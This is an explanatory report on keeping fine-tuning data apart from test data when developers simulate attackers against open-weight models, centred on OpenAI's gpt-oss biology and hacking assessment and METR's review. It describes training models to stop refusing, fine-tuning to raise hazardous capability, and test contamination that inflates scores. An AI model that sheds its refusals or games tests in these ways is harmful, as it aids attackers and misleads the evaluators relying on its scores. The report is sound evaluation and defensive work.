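| Exact items | The dough question, word for word | The answer to one question | Rewordings of the question |
| Reworded items, including semantic duplicates | The fridge and garage versions | Some good exercises | The passage that contains the answer |
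| Source documents | The handbook | Expert writing on the subject, often the best available | The same facts in other books |
| The whole topic | Everything about dough, or about baking | The subject itself | What the model learned in its original training |

Removing exact copies of test items from the fine-tuning data barely weakens an attacker's model, and removing reworded copies usually weakens it only a little. Reworded items can be good teaching material, as in the MBPP experiment, but an assessor can often replace them with other exercises of the same kind. Developers already check for both exact and reworded copies. For instance, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems, looking for shared text, near-copies and similar meaning. The comparison leaves out the reference answers, so it is not designed to catch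 a document that gives an answer without posing the problem.

Source documents are harder to replace. There is good reason to worry about them, since Prasad and colleagues cite a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) in which samples from the same source on both sides of a split were among the most common kinds of leakage. But question writers tend to pick important papers, so removing the sources also removes papers an attacker would want. Poor documentation adds to the loss. Outsiders don't know which papers in the WMDP collection the biology questions came from, so an assessor who wants to be sure of removing them has to drop the whole collection.

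A whole-topic rule, which removes everything on each topic a test covers, can remove most of a field. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to name the main topic of each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. The 584 resulting topics include anthrax and smallpox but also *E. coli*, antimicrobial resistance, CRISPR and gene therapy, so removing everything on them would leave little biology to train on.

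Leaving out related material would sacrifice a lot for protection the assessor may not need, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that merely similar text barely raised scores. However, they used only a small amount of fine-tuning, and related text may matter more in larger quantities. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for selecting pretraining data by its similarity to benchmark questions. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. So text can help prepare a model for a test without closely resembling it, though a moderately similar document could still contain answers.

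### Practice with the type of task

A model can know a fact and still fail to give it in the form a test requires. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when a language model learns to retrieve facts in different formats during its original training. The model could complete sentences with the right fact after about 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It was not competent at two other formats until 868,000 steps or later. An assessor who tested it at 100,000 steps in either of these last two formats would have concluded that it knew very little.

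Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much such differences affect comparisons between models. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later. For the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

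The researchers suspected that the newer models had simply had more practice, because developers had begun to mix question-and-answer material into the original training data. To test this, they trained every model on the same practice material before scoring it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterward, the difference between newer and older models was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained most, and some of them had been at chance level before.

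Leaked test questions could in principle have produced the same gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tested the models on two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which researchers usually score in cloze format. The newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU, and when the researchers put MMLU into cloze format, that lead disappeared. Memorized answers should have given the newer models some advantage in both formats, so a better explanation is that they had become good at multiple choice.

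The practice questions did not have to resemble the test in content to teach its format. Wang and Heckel point out that MMLU's practice set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, whereas the test covers general knowledge. A model can therefore learn a format from material that gives away no answers, so an assessor can include format practice even under the strictest exclusion rule. A lack of format practice doesn't always hide much of a model's ability, though, since such practice barely raised WMDP scores in *Deep Ignorance*.

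Lack of practice with a kind of test can hide much of the knowledge in weaker models. Without practice, the older models scored above chance on MMLU only once their original training reached about 10²² computing operations, the scale of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, one seventeenth as many, which is the scale of a model with 410 million parameters. A chance-level score on an unfamiliar kind of test is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

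Multiple choice is an easy case because a model can learn the format without learning the subject. Practice at finding faults in laboratory protocols, however, would probably also teach the model something about laboratories. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also warn that suitable practice material may be expensive, or may not exist for many tasks.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that evaluators should train all models on the same task data before comparing them. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. Afterwards, the organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

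In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models on the training questions for each of 24 benchmarks, then scored them on the test questions. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking of the models. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a share (1 + τ) / 2 of all model pairs in the same order, so the average share rose from 76% to 88%.

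The improvement appeared in 274 of 276 pairs of benchmarks. But Zhang and colleagues had left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. They also tested no model above 14 billion parameters. Their result is strong evidence for equal practice on tests where practice works, but weaker evidence that it will work on a new and difficult test.

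Training models on the same practice material would make the part of a release assessment that compares them fairer. For example, training gpt-oss's rivals on the material it used would have removed much of any advantage that gpt-oss gained from practice alone. This would not help when judging scores against a fixed threshold, because test answers in the practice material would raise every model's score.

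Scores also depend on which dataset a model is trained on. Wang and Heckel found large variations between training datasets on two other mathematics tests, in addition to the variation of more than 16 points mentioned earlier. If an assessor trains one model on a full dataset and another on a filtered one, the models' scores may therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the removed items. For instance, the filter may also have changed the mix of difficulty or style.

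Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs no separate training set. They first reward the model for solving a single question whose answer they supply, which teaches it the format. Then they have it answer the test questions many times without the answer key, and reward it for agreeing with its own most common answer. On the clinical diagnosis test, this raised one small model from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and a medical model from 69.4% to 86%. Without the initial example, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers and scored 25%.

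A rule against training on test items would forbid this method, although the model sees at most one answer. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of a mathematics test and scoring models on the other half, and the two scores were almost the same. That check can't detect overfitting to patterns that both halves share, as in the MuSR experiment. The method also can't supply facts the model never learned, and its inventors consider it unsuitable for writing code, where agreement between answers is weak evidence that they are correct. It could therefore reveal hidden biology knowledge, but it would not simulate an attacker who teaches the model something new and would be of little use for many hacking tests.

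### Leaving out a virus species or a whole genus

Biological foundation models, which learn from data such as genomes instead of ordinary text, provide a more direct test of what happens when an exclusion rule gets broader. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced the BioRiskEval tests and applied them to Evo 2, an open-weight genome model with 7 billion parameters. As a safety measure, Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data.

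Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses from one genus, a group of closely related species, but left one species out, then measured how well the model predicted that species' genomes. They ran this test once with papillomaviruses and once with herpesviruses. Both times, within 50 training steps (0.72 hours on one high-end processor), the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training.

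They repeated the experiment with a whole genus left out, training on the other genera of the same family.

| Left out of fine-tuning | Papillomaviruses | Herpesviruses |
|---|---|---|
| One species | Recovered within 50 steps | Recovered within 50 steps |
| One genus | Perplexity about 20% lower after 1,000 steps, but still above the harmless sequences | No significant improvement after 2,000 steps |

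The herpesvirus results are particularly easy to compare because the species left out in one case belongs to the genus left out in the other. Training for 50 steps was enough when the data included related species from that genus, but 40 times as many steps on about three times as many examples did not help significantly when the whole genus was missing. The amount of training is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

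Suppose an assessor scored the model on that one species. Removing only the species from the training data would hide almost none of the model's capability, because training on its relatives would make up for it. Removing the whole genus would leave the score low, but an attacker would have no reason to exclude the relatives and could train on them in under an hour. A supporter of strict separation could reply that the relatives are similar enough to count as semantic duplicates. Wei and colleagues call the quick recovery unsurprising, given how similar species within a genus are. The two cases still show that the amount of capability hidden by exclusion can jump from negligible to large between one level of a classification and the next. They cover only one model and two virus families, so they can't show where that jump occurs for other subjects.

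### What perplexity shows

Wei and colleagues measured prediction by perplexity. If a model gives the letters that actually occur in a sequence the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives each of the four DNA letters a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always predicts the right letter with certainty has a perplexity of 1. In a hypothetical case, a 20% fall would take perplexity from 3.5 to 2.8. Low perplexity shows that a model has learned regularities in a kind of sequence, but not that it could design a working virus or determine how dangerous one is.

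Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Evo 2 on influenza genomes, and its perplexity on them dropped sharply within 100 steps. But its internal representations became only slightly more useful for predicting a strain's virulence in mice, with the best correlation rising by about 5%. They conclude that perplexity may be a poor proxy for knowledge of virulence. The quick recovery on the missing species is therefore evidence about sequence modelling, and an attacker's actual gain could be much smaller.

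The same experiment shows that leaving data out can also remove less capability than a developer intends. Before any fine-tuning, Evo 2's best correlation with virulence was already 0.46, even though its developers had left these viruses out of the training data. Part of that may come from simple patterns in the data, because an ordinary language model with no training on genomes reached about 0.26 by the same method. Wei and colleagues stress that Evo 2's abilities remain limited and that their results do not show a real-world threat.

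A language model's perplexity seems to reflect what it could learn more than how it performs now. Zhang and colleagues ranked their models by perplexity on recent general text and compared that ranking with the benchmark rankings. Agreement was 0.48 without fine-tuning and 0.74 after it. The perplexity of base models before fine-tuning predicted their benchmark ranking afterwards even better, at 0.78. These figures concern general text and ordinary benchmarks, so they give only limited support for using perplexity in a dangerous-capability assessment.

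### Measuring distance from the test topics

Most subjects have no scale of relatedness like biology's species and genera. RippleBench provides a rough one for the topics covered by WMDP's biology questions. For each of the 584 topics, Rinberg and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the 1,000 articles closest in meaning and ranked them. Claude Sonnet 4, the language model that had named the topics, then extracted facts from the articles and wrote five multiple-choice questions per article. This produced 352,961 questions at known distances from the WMDP topics. The table shows how the ranks work for influenza B virus.

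| Rank | Examples of articles |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| Above 500 | Lists of films, British Library cyberattack |

The ranks are only a rough guide to relevance. An article ranked 400th for influenza may still be relevant, while one ranked 50th for a subject with little coverage may not be. Words with several meanings also produce false matches. The closest article to the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album called *Agent Orange*, and the sixth closest is about blood oranges. In a check, paid volunteers agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time when one topic was very close and the other distant, but no more often than chance when both were distant. Broad bands of ranks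 are therefore more reliable than individual ranks.

Rinberg and colleagues built the scale to study unlearning. They tested eight unlearning methods on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and all eight did the most damage to knowledge near the WMDP topics and less to knowledge further away. The models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the nearest topics. Rinberg and colleagues infer that unlearning suppresses answers to particular questions more than the knowledge behind them. Some of the gap may come from how the questions were written, since experts wrote the WMDP questions and a language model wrote the others from Wikipedia.

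An assessor could use the same scale to find where excluding material starts to reduce capability. They would fine-tune several copies of a model, removing a wider band of material from the data for each copy, and score every copy on the original test and on an independent one. The results might look like this invented example.

| Removed from the training data | Original test | Independent test |
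|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 52% |
| Exact and reworded items | 54% | 52% |
| Also articles up to rank 50 | 53% | 51% |
| Also articles up to rank 250 | 45% | 43% |

Removing the exact and reworded items lowers the score on the original test by 8 points and leaves the score on the independent test unchanged, so those 8 points were probably inflation. Extending the rule to rank 50 barely lowers either score. Extending it to rank 250 lowers both by 8 points, which suggests that the model has lost skill an attacker would have kept, so this assessor should stop at or near rank 50.

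The copies would need equal amounts of training, with other text replacing what the assessor removed. Because scores depend heavily on the choice of data, the assessor should also repeat the experiment with several training mixtures. RippleBench's answer options would need to be shuffled before its questions could serve as the independent test. The correct answer is C in 44.1% of the questions and B in another 37.6%, so a model could gain points by learning to prefer those letters.

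None of the experiments described so far measures the loss directly, by fine-tuning a language model with and without related material and comparing the two versions' scores on a dangerous-capability test. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest, since its filtered models scored lower on WMDP, but the filter removed hazardous biology from the original training data. Leaving the same material out of fine-tuning alone might lower scores much less, because a model originally trained on ordinary data has probably learned some of it already.

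## How OpenAI separated training and test data for gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights in August 2025. It fine-tuned one copy of a near-final version on biology and another on hacking. Wallace and colleagues describe the training, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds details about the tests. The two documents explain which hacking challenges OpenAI used for training and which it kept for the final test. For biology, they list the training sources and the tests but do not describe any comparison between them.

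### The biology training data and the tests

OpenAI trained the biology copy by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and let it use a web browser while it practised. The training material came from several places:

- Public question sets: the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP; Cloning Scenarios, a part of the LAB-Bench benchmark about copying and joining DNA; and BioLP-bench, a test of how well models understand laboratory protocols.
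- Internal sets: a biology translation set, multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry, and a brainstorming set on tacit knowledge (practical know-how that scientists rarely write down), which OpenAI made with the firm Gryphon Scientific.
- Protocols from the internet into which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.
- General material: browsing exercises from OpenAI's Deep Research product, and the data that taught the model to stop refusing.

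OpenAI then scored the model on four tests of its own and four from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. The table pairs each test with the most closely related training material.

| Test | What it asks | Related training material | Possible connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | Why an experiment failed, given a published protocol with an error in it | Cloning Scenarios | Another part of the same benchmark |
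| ProtocolQA | As above | Protocols with errors inserted by o3; BioLP-bench | Similar task, and perhaps some of the same public protocols |
| TroubleshootingBench, 52 questions | The same kind of question about unpublished protocols | Protocols with errors inserted by o3; BioLP-bench | Similar task |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on know-how relevant to biological threats | Brainstorming set on tacit knowledge | Same firm, similar subject |
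| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Brainstorming set on tacit knowledge | Same firm, perhaps a similar subject |
| SecureBio's four tests | Pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare expertise | WMDP and GPQA biology questions | Related subjects, and in three tests a similar answer format |

The shared public protocols are the most worrying of these connections. For example, a published protocol might tell the scientist to spin a sample for ten minutes, and o3 might change this to one minute. In learning to spot the error, gpt-oss would also learn that one minute is too short. A ProtocolQA question that shortens the same spin would be a semantic duplicate, and a question that alters another step of the same protocol would be source overlap. Both sets use protocols that anyone can find online, so they could easily share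 some by accident.

When a model with a browser took the ProtocolQA test, OpenAI blocked its access to certain sources, including protocols.io, where scientists publish their protocols. But Wallace and colleagues do not report whether they also kept the protocols behind the test's 108 questions out of the training exercises.

The connection through Gryphon Scientific is harder to judge because neither set is public. OpenAI calls the multiple-choice test uncontaminated because it made the questions in-house with Gryphon and never published them. That rules out a leak through the web, but the test could still overlap with OpenAI's own training data. People who write two sets on the same kind of know-how may well reuse facts or favourite examples. Only someone with access to both sets can check for this, and neither document reports that anyone did.

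The LAB-Bench connection is probably weaker. Cloning Scenarios and ProtocolQA share a publisher, but they test different skills. OpenAI also rewrote the ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers, which removes any advantage from having learned the style of the benchmark's wrong options.

Test results also influenced the choice of training data. Wallace and colleagues built the set of faulty protocols because early experiments showed that the model fell furthest short of human experts at debugging protocols. This is reasonable elicitation, since an attacker would also train the model on its weak points. But the paper describes no separate biology set for deciding when to stop training, and it plots scores on the test benchmarks throughout training. If those scores helped decide which version to keep, the final result would be slightly too high even if the training and test sets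 shared no questions.

There is some evidence that overlap did not add much. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to browser access and training not to refuse. On Gryphon Free Response, for example, the released model scores zero because it refuses to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeds the expert score of about 20%. If they are right, the biology material accounts for less than half of the gains, and any leaked answers account for only some of that. This does not rule out leaks in the model's original training, which would have raised scores both before and after fine-tuning.

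### Why METR asked for two changes at once

METR marked six of its 17 recommendations as urgent, and three of those concerned ProtocolQA. METR asked OpenAI to fine-tune on data more like ProtocolQA, run extra robustness checks on that test, and provide clear criteria for the High level, with a justification for including ProtocolQA in the assessment.

METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because it seemed likely to determine whether a new model would reach OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI had judged o3 to be close to that threshold, and ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. At least one reviewer recommended that OpenAI drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused because dropping it would have left a major gap. It told METR that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect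 errors, which its other tests could not measure.

To meet the first request, OpenAI used the protocols in which o3 had inserted errors. In response to the second, according to METR, it fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and rescored all the models. OpenAI also checked that the model never refused a question, and it commissioned TroubleshootingBench, a similar test built from protocols that are not online.

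The result would have been hard to interpret without both the extra training data and the new test. If OpenAI had not trained the model to debug protocols, a low ProtocolQA score might only have meant that OpenAI had not tried hard enough, and an attacker who did that training could do better. With the extra data but no new test, a high score might have meant that the model had seen the same protocols in training.

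The scientists who wrote TroubleshootingBench specialised in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering. They had to change at least several steps in any procedure that came from a publication. For each question they introduced a mistake, such as the wrong way of breaking up a tissue sample, and described the failed result. The model had to work out what had gone wrong.

OpenAI compared the models with the 12 human experts on only 52 questions, one of the three for each protocol. Its indicative threshold, the 80th-percentile expert's score, was 36.4%, or about 19 questions. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so a different group could have produced a noticeably different threshold. The models' scores are also uncertain, with a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points if a model answers each question once and gets about a third right.

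All the models scored below 36.4%. On ProtocolQA, they also scored below the experts' median of 42%. The fine-tuned gpt-oss therefore did not reach expert level on either the test its training data might have overlapped with or the test designed to avoid that overlap.

TroubleshootingBench controls well for leaked protocols but less well for shallow generalization. Both the training exercises and the test use working protocols with a mistake inserted, so a model could become good at noticing inserted mistakes without becoming equally good at diagnosing the accidental ones that spoil real experiments. This would have been a serious problem if the model had scored high, but it scored low even with this possible advantage, which makes OpenAI's conclusion safer.

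METR's published review mentions no comparison between the training data and the test questions, although OpenAI gave METR transcripts from tests of an earlier fine-tuned model, o4-mini, and a detailed description of the training data. OpenAI restricted the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but it says it did not change its conclusions.

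### Three sets of hacking challenges

For hacking, OpenAI used public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from competitions including CSAW, SekaiCTF and Google CTF. An in-house expert sorted them by difficulty, and OpenAI used each group for a different purpose.

| Material | Use |
|---|---|
| High-school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges, 264 in all | Training |
| Cybench, without the challenges that also appeared in OpenAI's other sets | Deciding when to stop training |
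| Professional challenges | Final test |
| Five simulated computer networks | Final test |

This design is better than the one Wallace and colleagues describe for biology, because they used Cybench to decide when to stop and so did not have to consult the final test. They also report checking for overlap and dropping a few Cybench challenges that appeared in their other sets. OpenAI withheld the fine-tuned model's score on collegiate challenges because the model had trained on them.

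The design keeps the tested challenges out of the training data, but both sets can include challenges from the same competition. One competition can have easy and hard challenges by the same organisers, so the training data may contain an easier challenge related to a professional one in the test set. Wallace and colleagues do not report checking for such related challenges.

Splitting by difficulty also meant that the model never practised on professional-level challenges, although a real attacker could download plenty of them along with their solutions. OpenAI could have trained the model on some of these challenges and held out the others, which would have simulated a stronger attacker but left fewer test questions.

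The training made little difference. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The fine-tuned model solved slightly more professional challenges than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model still scored 3 points below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without help.

Because the gain was so small, overlap could not have inflated the score much. If the training data had contained close relatives of many professional challenges, the score should have risen more. Zhuo and colleagues got larger gains, of about 10 points, by fine-tuning Qwen3 on past challenges. Wallace and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss gained less because it had already been trained extensively to use tools and carry out long tasks. Most of its remaining failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools, or abandoning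 promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

OpenAI also tried several other methods, such as training on successful runs by a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than 4 points. Allowing more attempts would eventually work, but OpenAI estimates that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

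### What the browser blocklist removed

The hacking model could also use a web browser, which would have let it look up published solutions. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues had o3 search for every website that held a write-up or the source code of a challenge. They repeated the search a few times to find more sites, then blocked them all. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag or name, except for a few names that are ordinary security terms. They saw no cases of cheating through the browser.

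For ProtocolQA and a virology test, OpenAI blocked a list of websites and used a classifier to check the model's browsing records for signs of cheating. Staff then reviewed every case the classifier flagged.

These measures stop a model from finding answers during the test, but not from using answers it learned earlier. All the hacking challenges were public, and gpt-oss's original training data run to June 2024, so the model may have been trained on some of the write-ups before OpenAI blocked them.

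Blocking whole websites also removes material that an attacker could use. An attacker's model, like a scientist, can troubleshoot a failed experiment by comparing the procedure with the original on protocols.io. On ProtocolQA that comparison would reveal the answer, so the block is necessary, but it also hides every other protocol on the site. Blocking only the protocols behind the questions would have handicapped the model less, provided that OpenAI could find all the copies.

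The same trade-off affects the finding that browsing helped little with hacking. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up helpful information in only 4%. OpenAI measured this with the most relevant sites removed from the browser. Some of the removed pages contained the answers, but the model could have learned general techniques from others on the same sites.

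### Where the documents disagree

Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while OpenAI's model card covers the released version, so the scores in the two documents can differ slightly. The documents also describe some of the tests and human baselines differently.

| Detail | Wallace and colleagues | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the 54% expert score on ProtocolQA | 80th percentile | "Consensus" score, with a median of 42% |
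| Expert score on tacit knowledge | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | 80% by consensus, 63% at the 80th percentile |
| Leading model on tacit knowledge | Fine-tuned gpt-oss is one point above o3 | o3 scores highest |
| Virology troubleshooting | 101 text-only questions, human average 22% | 350 questions with images, human average 40% |
| Simulated networks | All models score 0% unless they get hints | No model succeeds, even with hints |

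The virology figures differ because Wallace and colleagues used an updated version of the test and removed the questions that needed images. The label on the 54% matters little because every model also scored below the median.

The choice of baseline matters for tacit knowledge. All the models beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the expert consensus, so a developer could describe the same result as above or below expert level. METR apparently used the lower baseline, since it counted ProtocolQA as the only test on which o3 fell short. OpenAI has not shared its thresholds, so outsiders can't tell which baseline mattered for its decision.

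OpenAI's and METR's counts of recommendations do not match either. OpenAI reports 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an outside expert. It acted on 11 of these, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent. METR counts 17 of its own, of which six were urgent. That leaves five recommendations from the other reviewers but six urgent ones to account for, so the two organisations must have grouped or classified them differently. METR also writes that OpenAI adopted nine of its 17, but its own table adds up to eight. METR counts the requests for closer training data and for robustness checks on ProtocolQA as fulfilled, and these discrepancies do not affect them.

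### Why the scores may be too low

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their hacking data included many cryptography challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents used a basic setup, although earlier research had improved results by having one agent plan the work and delegate parts to others. The hacking model had common security tools, but Wallace and colleagues say more domain-specific software, or combining gpt-oss with other language models, could also have raised its scores.

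Wallace and colleagues also only lightly tested whether gpt-oss could be taught more biology. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. An attacker could restore that material through extended further training, which might add knowledge that rewarding good answers does not. As evidence against a quick gain, the researchers gave o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, the same training to stop refusing requests, and it scored about the same as gpt-oss on biology. But the two models may differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

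METR points out that the assumed attacker also had limits. METR was not asked to consider, for instance, a biology company that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and then publishes the retrained model for others to build on. Such a company might have far better data than OpenAI collected.

However, OpenAI's simulated attacker had some unusual advantages. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. They also used OpenAI's own training methods, which few outsiders could match.

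### Which conclusions survive inflated biology scores

Suppose that overlap did raise the fine-tuned model's biology scores by several points. The effect would be different for each of OpenAI's conclusions.

| Conclusion | Effect of inflated gpt-oss scores |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss debugs protocols less well than experts | Stronger, because its real skill would be lower still |
| gpt-oss is below o3 on most biology tests | Stronger, unless o3's scores were inflated by more |
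| gpt-oss beats most individual experts on tacit knowledge | Weaker |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss is generally the best open-weight model at biology | Weaker |
| Releasing gpt-oss adds little to what open-weight models can already do | Stronger, because its real lead would be smaller |

The first conclusion is the most secure, and OpenAI's decision depended heavily on it. The model did well on written questions about biological threats, so its failure at debugging protocols was the main sign in these tests that it had not reached the High level. If this conclusion is wrong, the reason is much more likely to be that OpenAI's simulated attack was too weak than that the scores were inflated.

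OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 because it had already judged o3 to be below High. But o3's training data may have included some of the test material. If that inflated o3's scores more than gpt-oss's, the two models' capabilities could be closer than they appear, or even in the opposite order.

The claim that gpt-oss is the best open-weight model is the least secure. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but OpenAI tested its main rivals (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) without fine-tuning or a browser. SecureBio tested DeepSeek R1 with a browser, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat it by only 3 to 5 points on average. Overlap between training and test data, or the effect of fine-tuning only one of the two models, could explain that whole lead.

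TroubleshootingBench is a partial exception because even the version of gpt-oss without the biology fine-tuning did significantly better than the other open-weight models. Overlap with the fine-tuning data cannot explain that version's lead, though the difference in tools might explain some of it.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what rival models could do in the worst case. They note that this makes a rival's matching or beating gpt-oss more convincing, because the rival was at a disadvantage. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without a browser. In a later version of the paper, for the ICLR 2026 conference, they conclude that the net new harm from the release is limited. Inflated scores would not undermine that conclusion, but it concerns only what gpt-oss added to existing models. If those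 models were already dangerous, a model that added little to them could be dangerous too.

### Later open-weight releases

Few developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025, each from a different developer, and concluded that gpt-oss was the only known case.

A search for assessments of open-weight models released in 2026 found none that describes malicious fine-tuning by the developer, and therefore none that explains how a developer separated the training data from the tests. The search covered some prominent releases but was not exhaustive.

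In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower" in its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Interpreting that rating requires knowing whether Meta tested the model only as released or also after hostile training.

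Meta then published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark, in October. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, it has 816 billion parameters. Meta had first offered Muse Spark as a closed model, and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers that earlier launch, including chemical and biological risks, hacking and loss of control. When assessing a closed launch, evaluators can count on the developer controlling access, but that control ends once the weights are public.

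Outside testers have filled part of the gap. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous tasks in SaferAI's evaluation. An attacker would therefore have little need to train away its refusals, but might still fine-tune it on biology or hacking data to improve its skills. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, also co-authored the risk framework discussed earlier, which recommends taking such fine-tuning into account.

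## How to separate the two sets and check the result

OpenAI explained how it kept its hacking challenges for training separate from those for testing, but neither OpenAI nor METR reported comparing the biology training exercises with the biology tests. An assessor can avoid this gap by following a series of steps in order, the most important of which come before any training.

### Choosing the test and the rule before the data

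The assessor first chooses the test, the threshold and the exclusion rule, and records them with a date. Someone who already knows the scores can usually find a reason to keep or drop a borderline item, so a rule written afterwards is much less convincing. For the earlier bread test, a workable rule might be:

- Remove every training item that repeats or rewords a test question, or whose solution also solves one.
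- Remove a passage if a reader could copy the answer to a test question from it.
- Keep everything else about baking, including the rest of the handbook.

The next step is to trace the sources of both sets. For each test question and training item, the assessor records the document behind it, who wrote it, and when and where it was published. If a model generated the item, the record should also name the text the model worked from, because a protocol with an inserted error still comes from the original protocol. Comparing the records can reveal that the two sets share a source, or that the same person wrote material for both, even when no sentences match.

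Tracing takes little work when a dataset's publishers have kept good records. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* draws its training data from 309 public tasks and checks the documentation of the collections they came from. The makers of one large collection had deliberately excluded two of the benchmarks that the study later used or adapted, and removed 44 tasks related to one of them. Where records are missing, as they are for the papers behind the WMDP questions, the assessor has to rely on searching.

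### Searching by wording, similarity and meaning

The assessor first searches for exact matches. They convert both sets to lowercase and remove punctuation, then look for identical items and shared runs of words, often 13 words long. This search is quick and finds copies, but it missed nearly all semantic duplicates in the earlier experiments.

The second search uses embeddings to rank the training items by their similarity to each test question. In a sample of the closest matches from the Olmo 3 data, Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60–85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, while almost none of the least similar pairs were. A cut-off at 0.8 would miss the duplicates below it, so it is safer to take a fixed number of the closest training items for every test question, whatever their similarity.

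A judge then reads each pair and decides whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. For a passage, the judge decides whether it reveals the answer. With 100 test questions and 500 candidates for each, there are 50,000 pairs, which is too many for experts but practical for a language model. If the model wrongly flags 5% of them, it could remove up to 2,500 harmless items and noticeably weaken the simulated attacker. A stronger model should therefore recheck the flagged pairs, and experts should label a few hundred pairs by hand to measure the rates of false flags and missed overlaps.

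The assessor can test the whole search by having someone reword fifty test questions and hide them in a copy of the training data. If the search finds only thirty, it probably misses many real duplicates too. When the questions are hazardous or private, the assessor should run the judge on their own machines so that no other company receives them.

### What two recent audits found

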